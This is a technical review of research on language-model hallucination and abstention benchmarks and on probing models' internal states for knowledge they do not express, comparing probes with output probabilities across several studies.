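Some current benchmarks now report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of questions a model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer:

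hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The table gives the results as shares of all questions, calculated from the published scores. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version without the questions that had become too easy, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
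| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed more often. Claude 4.5 Haiku got the fewest right and had the lowest hallucination rate, because it declined to answer most of the questions it didn't know. Fable 5.2 rarely gave a wrong answer, but it answered wrongly on more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

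The grading can also hide knowledge that a model does express. In one example from the grading instructions, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but the reply counts as "not attempted".

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose sizes are public, larger ones gave more right answers but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. On the v1.1 list, two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by the tiny LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A small model can have a low hallucination rate with very little knowledge if it declines to answer nearly every question it would get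 wrong.

At the other end, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes a rate of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, with 753 billion. The two models come from different companies, so the difference shouldn't be attributed to size. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that its own Arabic and English models, at all six sizes, usually admit when they can't answer a question, while most other open models tested guess. An abstention rate therefore measures a model's policy on when to answer, which its maker sets through training, intentionally or not.

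A model's tendency to answer or decline can change from one release to the next. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored seven points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Further training of the same model can also change this tendency. DeepSeek made one of its reasoning models by training Llama 3.3 70B on the output of a larger model. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), which includes questions that have no good answer, the original Llama got 78% of the answerable questions right and declined 66% of the questions it should have declined, while DeepSeek's version got 81% right and declined only 46%.

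Comparing sizes within one family is fairer, but models in the same family can still be trained differently. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that don't exist, so a model that declines isn't withholding anything. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally declined more reliably up to 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion model made up far more answers, and Llama 3 70B showed the same jump. In some cases these models did worse than the smallest in their family. Qwen's developers trained the models up to 14 billion parameters to imitate larger ones but post-trained the 32-billion model differently, so the jump may not come from size at all.

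## Scoring answers from a model's internal states

How often a model declines to answer depends on its training and on the prompt, so some researchers study the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, called its internal states, instead of the answer itself. If a pattern in those numbers separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers can use it to score any answer, including one the model would never give.

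### A true-or-false pattern without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a pattern without using any information about which statements are true. They turned each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They recorded a model's internal state for each statement and trained a small probe to turn each state into a probability of being true. The training makes this quantity as small as possible:

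(*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no))²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should when exactly one of the statements is true. The second part stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. The researchers also subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect which word the statement contained.

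The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. An ordinary probe with access to the right answers reached 83.7%. The formula is symmetric between true and false, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". The researchers tried both readings on each test set and reported the better result.

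Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models' accuracy changed little, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. UnifiedQA seems to have copied the errors in the prompt while still representing the right answer internally. However, they note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may be due to the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers in it.

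A bigger problem is that any property belonging to exactly one statement in each pair satisfies the formula, not just truth. If the prompt mentions a user's opinion, for example, the probe may learn which statement the user would agree with. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, their wording, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, an assumption that later research found doesn't always hold. Training a probe on labeled answers reduces this ambiguity, but researchers must already know the answers.

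### Errors show at the answer itself

A probe's accuracy on a long reply depends on which word it reads. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city," only "Hartford" makes the reply right or wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained labeled probes at different positions in the replies of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table gives the probes' AUC for telling right replies from wrong ones in one of these models, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

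| Source of the score | Trivia | Pronouns | Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the least likely token in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These probes transferred poorly between datasets. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of their ten datasets and tested it on another, it usually did better than guessing but rarely better than the token probabilities. It did better when both tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness rather than a single one for truth.

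Mistral also answered each question 30 times, and the probe chose among the answers. This made little difference on questions the model usually got right. On questions it mostly got wrong, or got right and wrong about equally often, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases. These groups leave a lot of room for improvement because, by definition, the model's usual answer is often wrong. But the probe could not have chosen so well if the internal states held no information about which answer was right.

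The probe at the end of the question did fairly well before the model had answered. It may have detected whether the question was hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting one model's successes from another model's internal states. On full sets of questions, the other model's states usually worked about as well as the model's own. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's.

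Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now gave an advantage of about 5%, but on math questions they gave none. A probe can therefore predict a model's errors fairly well with little access to anything specific to that model.

### Ranking answers to one question

In *Inside-Out*, the source of the Volvo example, Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking different answers to the same question. The question is equally hard whichever answer the probe is scoring, so its difficulty can't help with the ranking. The researchers pair every correct answer with every wrong one and define the model's knowledge of the fact as

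*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

*K* is 1 if every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and about 0.5 on average if the order is random. A stricter measure, *K*\*, is 1 when *K* is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its average over many questions is the share of facts the model knows perfectly.

*K* depends on how one scores the answers. Gekhman and colleagues compare their probe with three scores they call external, which use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of the whole answer. The second takes the *n*th root of that probability for an answer of *n* tokens. This corrects for length, since multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller number. The third, verification, is the probability that the model calls an answer correct when asked.

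The question about who produces the Volvo B58 has two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Score | Wrong answers below "Volvo" | Wrong answers below "Volvo Buses" | *K* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer probability | 3 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Answer probability, corrected for length | 2 | 0 | 2/8 |
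| Verification | 2 | 3 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 4 | 4 | 8/8 |

"Volvo" ranks second by answer probability, behind "BMW", but "Volvo Buses" ranks last. In verification, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a miss. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so *K*\* is also 1.

*K* depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 of being correct, "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. A cutoff of 0.5, applied to each answer separately, would have rejected all six.

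### How to train the probe

The researchers asked about 1,700 questions of four kinds: who a person married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician. They chose these kinds because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess, whereas a question about a capital city has only about 200 possible answers.

For each question, the researchers took the model's most probable answer by greedy decoding and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. This covered most of what the models were likely to say. For Mistral on the questions about authors, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability covered. In 64% of cases, the samples didn't include the dataset's reference answer, so they added it by hand.

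Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of its grades and estimate that over 99% of all its grades were right. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer would have rejected 60 to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the kind of question.

The probe is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in an internal state by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, after removing those that overlapped with the test. They trained a probe for each layer of the model and kept the one that did best on about 200 further questions.

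Earlier researchers trained probes in two main ways. Some paired the reference answer with a made-up wrong one. Models often assign low probability to made-up answers, so the probe may learn to detect probability instead of correctness. Others used whatever a model answered, right or wrong. Models tend to be right when they know the fact and wrong when they don't, so the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the fact, which would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used only questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding. They took the correct answer as the positive example, then sampled at temperature 2 until the model gave a wrong answer to use as the negative one. The probe then had to learn what distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one when the model presumably knows the fact. They did not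 test whether this works better than the earlier methods.

The design may have a weakness. The positive examples were the model's most probable answers, while the negative ones came from unusually random sampling, so a probe could do well in training by detecting which answer was more probable. Such a probe would add little to the answer probability, which makes the results on improbable correct answers particularly informative.

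### A gap that varies between models

The study tested post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe gave a higher average *K* than any external score, and the differences were statistically significant. The average relative gap was 40%, which could mean, for example, a *K* of 0.70 for the probe and 0.50 for an external score.

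The gap varied widely between models. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral if the average weights the three models equally. Gekhman and colleagues suggest differences in training data, methods or architecture as likely reasons. Gemma's prompt also lacked the option to answer "None", which the other two models had.

Llama's gap was small because verification, the best external score for every model, worked especially well for it. The probe's lead over the other two external scores was much larger, so even with a small gap, Llama could often recognize a right answer that it was unlikely to write. Gekhman and colleagues count what verification finds as expressed, so their gap leaves out some knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's ordinary answers.

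Their definition of hidden knowledge also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they tested only three. A better external score could shrink the gap. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to information from the output raised the AUC for spotting errors by only 0.002 to 0.06. But a better probe could widen the gap. The original researchers needed only one successful probe to show that a gap exists, and did not look for the best one.

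### Right answers that never appear

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The probe nevertheless sometimes put the reference answer first once the researchers had added it to the list. They report two figures for this:

- On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.
- On 7.2%, the case also met a stricter definition: no correct answer appeared in any wording, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and *K*\* was 1.

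The limit on probability can't explain much of the difference between the figures. An answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000, so nearly all the missing answers should have been below that limit anyway.

Luck could explain some of these cases. In the Volvo example, a random order would put both correct answers on top one time in 15. But most questions probably had many more candidates. For the questions about marriage, the grading covered about 315,000 different answers, or more than 200 per question for each model, so a random order would rarely put the right one first.

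These cases also show that the probe doesn't just measure how probable an answer is, since the model almost never gives these answers. But the probe may be recognizing their style. Its positive training examples all exactly matched names in the dataset, and the answers the researchers added by hand came from the same dataset. The researchers could test this by adding a wrong name from the dataset to each list and checking how often the probe ranks it first.

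Calderon and colleagues measured recall failures, and Gekhman and colleagues later recovered answers with thinking. Both results also suggest that models store answers they rarely give, and neither depends on a probe. The thinking experiments included the same four kinds of question but used other models, so they don't confirm that the probed models had stored the particular facts the probe found.

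### Letting the probe choose

If a probe can recognize right answers, it should help a model give more of them. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each method of choosing among the 1,000 samples, and with greedy decoding for comparison.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
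| A random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| The most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 |
| The most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| The probe's first choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| The probe's first choice, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| A correct answer whenever there is one | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

Choosing answers with the probe raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. Picking the most probable answer gave 22.3%. The comparison leaves out verification, the strongest external score, so it doesn't show whether asking the model to check its own answers would have worked as well.

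Adding the reference answer to the list of sampled answers raised the average to 32.0%. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much the probe's usefulness depends on the list it chooses from. In many other cases, the samples included a correct answer but the probe failed to pick it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have produced some of these correct answers by guessing.

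The models also rank differently depending on the measure. Gemma had the widest gap in *K* but gained the least when the probe chose its answers, improving by one point, or about five with the reference answer added. Llama had the narrowest gap but gained 3.3 and 12.4 points. *K* rises with every wrong answer that a correct one outranks, while the probe chooses correctly only if a correct answer ranks first. The baselines also differ, since the gap in *K* is measured against verification and the gain from the probe's choices against greedy decoding, so it is hard to say which of the two models has more hidden knowledge.

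### Other questions and larger models

Probes have outperformed models' own answers on multiple-choice questions too. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes a probe trained to find the right option, which did so more often than the model itself. A second probe, trained to predict which option the model would choose, was often more than 90% accurate. The internal states therefore contained information about both the right answer and the one the model was about to give.

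In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models trained on language models' internal states often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The linear models needed only a few dozen labeled examples. This held for all the language models tested, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. But a statistic such as a region's income is easier to estimate from related information than an author's name is. The internal state may encode that a region is prosperous without containing the income figure, and the linear model may learn from its labels how to convert prosperity into a figure.

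Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with nine billion parameters or fewer, because sampling and grading so many answers takes a lot of compute. Their three models are similar in size and come from different companies, so *Inside-Out* can't show whether hidden knowledge grows with size.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes in one family, OLMo 2. Its training data is public, so they could write multiple-choice questions about facts known to be in the data, including facts about names that occur only once in it. On rare facts, they report a probe score of 84% but only 54% correct answers, and say that the gap narrows as the models grow. The two figures measure different things, since the probe score describes how well a probe separates right from wrong. Some of the 84% may also not reflect stored knowledge, because the probe for the 7B model scored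 61% and 64% on two sets of questions about events after the model's release, which it could not have stored.

Their results for all the questions based on web pages, covering both common and rare facts, show how much the trend depends on the prompt.

| Measure | 7B | 13B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, no examples in the prompt (%) | 70.1 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| Probe score, no examples (%) | 83.3 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
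| Correct answers, five examples (%) | 76.0 | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| Probe score, five examples (%) | 81.5 | 83.6 | 85.3 |

Without examples, the probe is 13 points ahead in the smallest model and two points behind in the largest, partly because its own score falls. A larger model probably doesn't hold less information about these facts, so the fall may come from the probe or the prompt. With five examples, the difference is about five points in both models. There is no sign with either prompt that the gap is wider in the 32B model than in the 7B one.

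## How much hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities

A probe can be right more often than a model's answers without finding anything that isn't already in the model's output. For example, when the right answer scores a close second, the model answers wrongly even though the right answer's high score is visible in the output. To show that a model has hidden knowledge, a probe therefore has to beat the output scores as well as the answers. Villuri and colleagues measured both probes and output scores, and found that most of what their probes detected was already in the output.

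### A model that always answers YES

In their main experiment, Qwen3-0.6B judged 1,200 conclusions and answered YES every time. Each of the 600 invalid conclusions differed from a valid one by a single change, usually one that reversed its meaning. In a few, two nouns were simply swapped, so the invalid conclusion contained the same words as the valid one.

The problems came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 subject areas. The researchers trained a probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The probe's AUC was 0.96, which it could not have reached by memorizing the problems. Some of this came from the plausibility of the conclusions rather than logic, since a probe reached 0.82 even when the model was not given the premises. But when the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones in different roles, the probe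 scored 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them, so the model had worked out at least some of the logic.

The output margin reached an AUC of 0.89 with no training. A model that must choose between the two words answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, so the model would answer YES every time. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, where the standard deviation measures how far the margins typically lie from their average. The table illustrates this using six invented margins with an average of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 1.

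| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 4.1 | New answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 6.2 | YES | 2.1 | YES |
| Valid | 5.3 | YES | 1.2 | YES |
| Valid | 4.4 | YES | 0.3 | YES |
| Invalid | 4.8 | YES | 0.7 | YES |
| Invalid | 3.8 | YES | −0.3 | NO |
| Invalid | 3.1 | YES | −1.0 | NO |

The valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89, the same as in the experiment. But only three of the six original answers are right. Subtracting 4.1 from every margin leaves their order unchanged and makes five answers right.

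The researchers used 29 structures to choose how much to subtract from the real margins (about 2.9) and tested that number on the remaining structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin worked just as well and required no labeled answers, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

Someone who asks the model a single question can't make this correction, so the knowledge is still hidden from that user. The right number also depends on how the question is worded. A number chosen for one wording gave 77 to 83% accuracy on another wording with a similar offset, but only 63 to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

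### Why worked examples have the same effect

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about 82%. The margin's AUC hardly changed, rising from 0.88 to 0.89, but the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, so the examples mostly did what the subtraction had done. This fits Reynolds and McDonell's argument that examples in a prompt mainly help a model use an ability it already has.

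Letting the model think first raised accuracy to 90%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could have achieved. So thinking probably helped the model work out the answer, rather than just making it more willing to say NO.

The base version of the same model already preferred YES, with margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the preference did not come from post-training. The 4B base model's margins were close to balanced. The researchers also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance even for models that ranked the conclusions well.

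An output can mislead because the model mixes up the answer labels, as well as because the threshold is wrong. When Qwen3-4B was asked to answer B if a conclusion followed and A if it didn't, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes a similar difficulty when "No" has to mean that an answer is correct. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts were then no better than guessing, while Qwen2.5-14B's scored 0.80.

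Researchers can also read the output probabilities in the wrong place. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that a software library looked up the probability of "True" where Qwen3 models were about to write something else. The resulting scores were no better than chance on one set of questions and worse than chance on another, so even a weak probe would look good by comparison.

### Telling a wrong threshold from missing knowledge

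When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and a probe to distinguish three possible causes.

| Cause | Margin | Probe | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The threshold is wrong | Separates right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | Subtracting one number, or adding examples |
| The signal is lost before the output | Near chance | Separates right from wrong | Using the internal states |
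| There is no signal to find | Near chance | Near chance | Neither |

They call the second cause concealment, even if the model was never trained or instructed to withhold anything. The logic results mostly fit the first cause, but the probe still beat the margin by 0.076, which fits the second a little. A failed probe is weaker evidence than the last row suggests, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

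To check that the method doesn't find knowledge where there is none, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and asked whether the ant finished at a given position. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was little knowledge to find. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.59 and 0.70.

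The short-path results also limit the claim that hidden knowledge is mostly in the output. The margin captured 83% of the probe's advantage over guessing on the logic problems but only 43% on the short paths, where more of the signal was available only inside the model. The researchers' conclusion is a better fit for the problems this model could judge well than for those it could only partly solve.

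### The gap from 0.6B to 8B

The same logic problems give a comparison within one family of models.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers, free reply (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Right answers, only YES or NO allowed (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

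The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in its free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. It was right in 93.7% of the others. Its lower score came from failing to follow the format instruction, not from knowing less or withholding answers.

The probe's lead shrank almost to nothing in the larger models, though we would expect it to grow if larger models hid more. But an AUC can't go above 1, and the margin's AUC had already reached 0.98 in the 4B model, which left room for a lead of only about 0.02. These problems are too easy for the larger models to show much of a gap. The 95% interval for the lead at 8B, from zero to 0.019, is also wide compared with the small gap left to explain.

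The probe's remaining lead may still matter when the model is wrong. The 4B model misjudged 82 conclusions, and the probe judged 63% of them correctly. The probe also made mistakes where the model had been right, so its overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%.

A trend that ends at eight billion parameters is also weak evidence about the models that readers think leave the most unsaid. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5 would make it 500 to 600 times larger. Harder problems, on which a large model's margin scores perhaps 0.8, would be a better test than running the same problems on a larger model.

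### Choosing from a list

Multiple-choice questions extend the comparison to models with up to 32 billion parameters. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo compared models' answers with a probe's. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the probe did about as well as the model on most tests of knowledge. On social science, STEM, school science and medical research, the difference ranged from 0.6 points in the model's favor to 0.2 in the probe's. The probe led by 2.5 to 5.5 points on reasoning, by about 20 on TruthfulQA, and by up to 29 on a test of social bias.

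In the test of social bias, the right answer to about half of the questions is "undetermined", because the information given isn't enough to answer them. Llama chose that option only 13 to 27% of the time, and the probe chose it 38 to 51% of the time. The probe learned in training how often this option is right, so at least part of its lead probably comes from correcting Llama's threshold for choosing it.

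Something similar may happen on TruthfulQA, where the right answer often contradicts a popular belief. A probe trained on such questions could learn to favor answers that sound skeptical. A classifier trained only on the text of the options would show how much of the probe's lead this explains.

For Qwen3, the probe's lead on TruthfulQA falls with size, but so does the number of mistakes the models make.

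| Model | Model's right answers (%) | Probe's lead (points) | Lead as a share of the model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 22.2 | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6 | 14.2 | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.5 | 9.6 | 47% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is nearly constant. The larger models leave out less, but a probe could correct about the same share of their mistakes as of the smaller models' mistakes. The same pattern appeared in tests that supplied the first token of an answer. Someone who studied only the models' mistakes would therefore have no reason to think that larger models hide less, even though their total gap is smaller.

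The result can depend on how researchers read the model's choice. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions to find the average difference between a model's internal states for right and wrong answers. They then scored new answers by how far the model's internal states lay in that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this method chose the right answer 80% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 59% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 48% and 46% using the models' own probabilities.

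However, those probabilities came from scoring each answer's text separately, without showing the model the list of options. When Park and colleagues showed the same two models the options, the models chose correctly 91% and 85% of the time. Their version had three options instead of four, which made guessing somewhat easier, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

The direction also gave no benefit when a model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions and used the direction to choose among them. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have scored 46.7%. They attribute the lack of benefit to the answers' format, which differed from that of the 50 questions. The benefit also depended on which questions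 the direction came from. On TruthfulQA, a direction taken from the test's own questions beat the probabilities of three small models by 38 to 45 points, but one taken from the science questions beat them by only 5 to 13.

### Unequal comparisons

Probes have an advantage over a model's ordinary answers because they learn from labeled examples of the task. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined why the two disagree in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older models. In some cases, the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. In others, the probe and the model each did better on a different group of questions. The paper used the label "deception" only for cases where both were confident and the probe was right. It took the label from earlier work and did not claim that the models intended anything.

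Such cases were rare on search queries and science questions and common only on a set of true-or-false claims, where GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. A score so close to 50% may mean GPT-J mostly gave one answer, as Qwen3-0.6B did. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each test and thought a better one might change this result in particular.

They also found that the outputs contained information the probe had missed. On the science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%, but answers based on a weighted average of their probabilities were right 90.5% of the time. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on the questions, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets. So some of the probe's lead came from its training on the task, which the original model had not had.

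More recent studies compare probes with stronger alternatives. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. Other measures taken from the output could not recover the rest. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which tested whether a model was susceptible to misleading shortcuts in physics problems, a probe scored 0.760 and a fitted measure of the spread of the output probabilities scored 0.727, a difference too small to tell the two apart. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that internal states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three points over features of the prompt.

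When a model writes a longer answer, even the visible text can be enough to predict whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without examining internal states. The probes also looked better when the researchers graded answers by matching keywords than when they graded them carefully.

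*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a larger advantage for internal states early in a reply. Among replies that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens, a probe of the internal states predicted the eventual result with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. But a language model trained to judge the visible text was a stronger baseline than those features, and the probe did not clearly beat it across questions.

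### Information a model holds but may not use

A probe that beats every reasonable score from the output might still have learned the task from its labels rather than found the answer in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the tags. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only memorize them.

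| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes seem equally good on the real tags, but the neural network can memorize almost anything, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the random task gives it the same tag every time, so a probe does best by memorizing each word's tag.

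A control task is useful but not enough when testing for knowledge of facts or logic, because a linear probe could pass it by detecting that a question is easy or that an answer sounds plausible. Villuri and colleagues therefore compare their probes with what someone could predict without access to the model's internals, and also test them on new logical structures.

Finding information in a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing information from BERT's internal states. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until no new probe could beat the simplest guess. They then checked whether BERT could still predict words.

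A probe of BERT's internal state was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Removing information about detailed parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some of that drop came from removing so much of the internal state, but removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy only to 56.5%. Across six kinds of information, how well a probe could read the information did not predict how much BERT's word predictions depended on it.

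The output margin determines which of the two words the model prefers, so any information in it already affects the output, even if a wrong threshold keeps the answer the same. The extra information that a probe finds, however, could be a by-product that plays no part in answering. Villuri and colleagues did not remove it to find out.

Changing a model's internal states can at least show what its later layers respond to. Park and colleagues edited the part of the internal state that predicts a model's choice so that it matched the probe's verdict. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. Because the edit supplied the verdict, the result doesn't show that the model normally uses it. In Qwen2.5 7B, similar edits raised accuracy on questions without answer options by only 2.5 points.

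*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead copies hidden states from a run in which the model writes out a chain of thought into a run in which it answers directly. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen2.5 7B produced the right answer when copied. Because the model's own later layers turn the copied information into an answer, this method comes closer to testing whether the model can use that information.

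### Rare facts and many rivals

Gekhman and colleagues found an average gap of 40% on factual questions, which is harder to explain by a wrong threshold. Their measure depends only on the order of the answers, and subtracting the same number from every score would not change that order. Their probe also did better than the model's own judgment of each answer, which is close to the YES-NO margin. Their models had seven to nine billion parameters, about the size at which Villuri and colleagues found a lead of only 0.008, so the difference between the results probably comes from the task.

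A logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, and the answer is one of two words. To name the author of an obscure book, however, a model has to recall one name from what may be hundreds of candidates. The probability of a name also depends on how common it is and how many ways there are to write it. A rare name can therefore get a low probability even when the model has linked it to the book, and correcting this would require adjusting each answer's probability by a different amount.

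*Revealing economic facts* is consistent with this reply, since internal states had their clearest advantage over written answers on less common statistics. But a comparison with written answers can't show that the output probabilities lacked the information.

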